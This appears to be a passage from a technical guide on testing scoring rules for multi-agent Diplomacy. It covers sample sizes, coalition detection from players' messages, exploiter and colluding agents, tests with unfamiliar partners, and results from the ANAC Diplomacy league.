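| Both hold | 0.333, 0.333 | 0.271, 0.081 |
| Only the third player raids | 0.267, 0.267 | 0.183, 0.089 |
| Only the second player raids | 0.267, 0.267 | 0.252, 0.044 |
| Both raid | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Under draw-size scoring, each player does better by holding, whatever the other does, so the leader never wins. Under sum-of-squares, the second player should still hold, but the third should raid, and the leader wins one game in five. That 20% risk is an invented figure, but raiding is the third player's better choice at any risk below the 28% threshold worked out earlier. Based on this miniature, the designer can check full games for solos that follow a small power's attack on its ally.

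A miniature can also show whether the learning method works. Anthony and colleagues tested their method on a many-player version of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields. This game is small enough for a computer to find the exact best reply to any strategy. Training agents by repeated exact best replies worked badly, but the sampled replies they later used in Diplomacy worked much better. If agents can't find the known solution to a miniature, the designer should fix the learning method before changing the payoffs.

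### Running the same agents under two rules

To compare payoff rules fairly, the designer trains or prompts identical agents under each rule and keeps the opponents, countries, playing advice and amount of training the same. *The Energy Society* (2026) is a good example for prompted agents. Five language-model agents choose jobs over 30 rounds, and the main difference between the two conditions is a sentence telling them to maximise either their own energy or everyone's total. Both conditions use the same five random seeds, so the agents face the same jobs. Reusing seeds probably helps less in Diplomacy, where the games will diverge as soon as one agent gives a different order.

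Trained agents need several runs under each rule, because the random seed alone can change how they play. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes agents that collected resources under several reward rules, with ten seeds for each. Giving every agent the group's average reward produced the highest total, but the total alone would not have shown that one agent always ended up collecting the least valuable resource. When each agent kept its own reward, the total was lower and the agents' earnings were more balanced.

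The two rules should also use the same scale. Multiplying every payoff by 100 makes no difference to an agent that maximises its expected payoff, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that most of the language models tested moved further from textbook strategies such as tit-for-tat as the stakes rose. If one prompt offers 1 point for a solo and the other offers 100, the designer can't tell whether the rule or the size of the numbers changed the play.

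An agent's average score can change with the scoring rule even when its play doesn't. When Gray and colleagues rescored all of SearchBot's games against people by sum-of-squares, its average rose by 4.3 points. The designer should therefore score both sets of games under both rules. If seven copies of one agent play each other for a fixed total, they average 14.3% however they behave, so the designer has to compare what happened in the games instead.

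| What to record | Details to keep | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solos | The year, and who lost the final centre | Allies who raid each other, or a player who gives the game away |
| Draws | Number of members, their centres, and the year | Draws that are worth too much, or a pact that always ends the same way |
| Eliminations | The year, and who attacked | Players removing weak neighbours just before a draw |
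| Length | Years played, and whether the time limit ended the game | Stalling, or a rush in the last year |
| Broken agreements | The promise, the order given, and whether the order was valid | Betrayals, as distinct from mistakes |
| Support between players | Who helped whom, and whether the help was decisive | Cooperation that works, as distinct from friendly signals |

The designer should keep the full orders and messages as well as these totals. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* notes that two models can cooperate equally often while following quite different strategies.

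### Detecting coalitions from messages and moves

Broken agreements are hard to count because players rarely write a promise in a form that a program can compare with their orders. *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for human Diplomacy games with messages. It looks for agreements about particular units, such as Italy's promise to Austria to move a fleet to the Eastern Mediterranean.

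First, the language model GPT-4o lists the places that two players mention to each other. A smaller model from Cicero then predicts each unit's order twice, once without the conversation and once with it. The detector discards units that the two players couldn't coordinate, and units whose likely moves involve none of the places mentioned. For the rest, a simple classifier decides whether the conversation changed the prediction enough to suggest an agreement.

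The researchers labelled five games by hand. They found agreements in only 444 of 16,962 cases, where a case is one unit on one turn with one pair of players. They trained the classifier on 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest.

| Method | Reported agreements that were real | Real agreements found | Combined score (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 26% | 47% | 0.34 |
| Classifier without the filter | 43% | 45% | 0.44 |
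| Both together | 63% | 48% | 0.55 |

The combined method still misses about half of the agreements, and more than a third of its reports are false. The test set contained only about 90 real agreements, so these figures are rough.

In the rest of the researchers' 140 games, the detector reported 11,008 agreements, and players gave the agreed order in 8,344 of them, or 76%. This is an unreliable estimate of how often people keep their word, because a false report may name an order that the player was going to give anyway and so count as a kept promise. If 63% of the reports were real, players kept 91% of their real agreements if they gave the named order in half of the false reports, but only 67% if they gave it in 90% of them.

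A second stage estimates which agreements will last. For each player, it multiplies the value of the position the agreement should lead to by the probability, judged partly from the conversation, that the partner will keep it, and then multiplies the two players' results together. To test this, Kulkarni and colleagues ranked each agreement among alternatives with different orders for the same units. An agreement scored 1 for ranking first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. In the strictest version of the test, any rank below first scored 0.

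In that version, agreements that players kept averaged 0.74 and those they broke averaged 0.26. Ranking by Cicero's estimate of the position alone gave 0.36 and 0.37, so the value of a deal by itself didn't predict whether players would keep it.

A designer can still use an imperfect detector to compare two payoff rules if it makes the same errors under both. The errors may differ, because a rule that encourages betrayal could also make agents vaguer about their promises. Cicero's model also learned from human conversations, and other language models may phrase their agreements differently. The designer should therefore label some games played under each rule by hand to check the detector. In games without messages, the designer can count how often two players support or attack each other and compare that with the average for the same two countries, since neighbours have more chances to do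 both.

### How many games to play

SearchBot's results give an idea of how many games a comparison needs. Its average score over 116 games against people had a standard error of 3.2 points. A standard error is the spread of individual results (their standard deviation) divided by the square root of the number of games, so the spread was

3.2 × √116 = 34.5 points.

This is large because about half the games were defeats and a solo scores 100. If σ is the spread and δ is the difference the designer wants to detect, the number of games needed under each rule is

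n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the rules don't differ, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. Detecting a difference of five points takes about 750 games under each rule.

| Difference to detect | Games under each rule |
| --- | --- |
| 10 points | 190 |
| 5 points | 750 |
| 2.5 points | 3,000 |
| 1 point | 18,600 |

With the same spread, a test of 20 games under each rule could reliably detect only differences of about 31 points or more. *Democratizing Diplomacy* kept the country and opponents fixed to reduce the spread. This makes small samples more useful, but the results may not apply to other countries or opponents.

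The formula also assumes that games are independent, but games from the same training run are not. Suppose the designer trains five agents under each rule, plays 150 games with each agent, and the agents' true averages vary from run to run with a spread of three points. The chance of detecting a five-point difference then falls from 80% to about 50%. Training ten agents under each rule and playing 75 games with each would raise it to about 60% with the same total number of games.

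Counting events can take fewer games than comparing scores. If 40% of games end in a solo under one rule and 50% under the other, about 385 games under each rule give the same 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Adding players that abuse the rule

Agents may overlook a loophole in ordinary training, so the designer should add an exploiter, a player trained to score as highly as possible against opponents that don't adapt. Gray and colleagues wanted to test SearchBot this way, but it took at least a minute per turn, so they trained an exploiter against six copies of a faster network that imitated it. The exploiter scored at least 42%, compared with 54% against the network that imitated people. SearchBot is probably harder to exploit than its imitation. Anthony and colleagues' strongest exploiters won 48% of their games.

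An exploiter may score highly because the agents make tactical mistakes, not because the payoff rule is faulty. The designer can check by training an exploiter under each rule and examining how it earned its points. If both exploiters win in the same way, the agents are weak. If one of them profits by letting the leader win in return for centres, the rule needs changing. A simple hand-written program that always offers the leader this deal would take less work and could be tried first.

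The designer should also train a colluding pair, in which each player maximises the two players' combined payoff. If payoffs always total 1, two average players out of seven get 0.286 between them. If the colluders get 0.40, the other five lose an average of 0.023 each. The designer should compare the pair with two ordinary agents playing the same countries, and test both neighbours and distant powers. The pair should also play a series of games, since it may learn to take turns winning. If it gains much more under one rule than the other, the designer can change that rule or use the remedies against prearranged draws, such as secret votes and new opponents for each game.

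### Testing with unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can develop habits that fail with other players, as DORA's did. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a set of tests for groups of learning agents, therefore adds players that the agents never met in training. These players are the majority in visitor mode and the minority in resident mode.

The two modes test different skills. One scenario in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) puts a trained agent in a kitchen with three cooks who each try to do every job themselves. The agent has to notice that nobody is helping and work alone. In another, one such cook joins three trained agents, which have to keep cooperating even when the cook gets in their way.

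The choice of partners affects the result. The agents that Anthony and colleagues trained soon stopped improving against DipNet alone, but they improved throughout training against a mixture of 15 stronger agents. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* also uses a fixed population, adding one new agent to it and then drawing all seven players at random for each of 1,000 games.

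Diplomacy researchers also often use the one-against-six format, in which one copy of an agent plays six copies of another. If the lone agent scores above 14.3%, an equal share among seven players, the others would have reason to switch to its strategy. But the score doesn't show what would happen once they had all switched. The lone agent might succeed by taking centres from the other six while they defend against the leader, and in a game between seven such agents, nobody would defend against the leader.

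The remedy is to vary how many players are copies of the agent. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) did this with language models in a six-player game where players pay towards a common target and risk losing their remaining money if the group misses it. The table shows the average payoff per copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 in the low-risk version.

| Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 | Others are Grok 4.20 | Others are Qwen3-235B |
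| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23.0 | 17.1 |
| 3 | 20.3 | 18.0 |
| 5 | 19.6 | 18.7 |
| 6 | 19.0 | 19.0 |

A lone Haiku did best among copies of Grok, which contributed the most towards the target. Haiku's payoff fell as more copies of it replaced Grok, but rose as more copies replaced Qwen. Testing a single Haiku would therefore have overstated how well a group of Haikus does when the other players were Grok, and understated it when they were Qwen. Each result for a mixed group is an average of only ten games, so the small differences may be due to chance.

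### What a negotiation contest failed to separate

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an annual contest for negotiating programs, held a Diplomacy league from 2017 to 2019. IIIA-CSIC's website for the league's software, *BANDANA*, lists an agent called Frigate as the 2017 winner and no winner for 2018. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2020) report in *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* that no entrant in 2017 or 2018 outperformed a program that didn't negotiate.

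In 2019, each entrant added a negotiating method to D-Brane, a program that chooses moves but makes no deals. In the first round, four copies of an entrant played three copies of D-Brane that did not negotiate, and the organisers gave the entrant countries that were known to work well together. In the second round, the entrants played each other. To win, an entrant had to beat D-Brane in the first round and every opponent in the second. If none did both, the prize went to the agent with the most proposals accepted by others in the second round. The table leaves out a fifth entrant, which was too slow for the second round.

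| Agent | First-round score | Second-round score | Proposals accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D-Brane, silent | 15.15 | 5.56 | – |
| Saitama | 14.75 | 4.88 | 9,091 |
| Oslo A | 14.62 | 6.68 | 4,393 |
| DipBrain | 14.56 | 5.06 | 4,373 |
| BackstabAgent | 14.47 | 4.20 | 6,585 |

No entrant beat D-Brane in the first round, so the number of accepted proposals decided the winner. Saitama won, even though it scored less than the silent program in the second round. BackstabAgent had the second-highest number of accepted proposals but the lowest score of the four entrants. Counting accepted proposals rewarded agents for making deals, whether or not the deals helped them.

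Oslo A did best in the second round with a simple method. It used D-Brane to choose moves that assumed no deals, then asked the other players to support those moves. Its designers had meant it to answer offers too, but bugs prevented this, so it could benefit from others' help without promising any in return. Four copies of Oslo A made no deals because none of them accepted proposals. The second round alone would have made it look like a successful negotiator.

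The first-round scores are also hard to interpret. Without deals, Oslo A should have played like D-Brane, yet it scored 0.53 less, perhaps because of chance or the countries it was given. The other three entrants scored 0.40 to 0.68 less than D-Brane, a similar shortfall, so their scores don't show whether their deals hurt them. Aydoğan and colleagues also found that many agents had bugs and that most proposed deals only for the current turn, so those agents couldn't arrange to return a favour later.

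The organisers could have measured the value of negotiation more directly by having each entrant play the same countries twice, once with its messages on and once with them off. Researchers can still run this test, since IIIA-CSIC provides all the agents from the three years for download. A designer testing a new payoff rule could also use these agents as unfamiliar partners.
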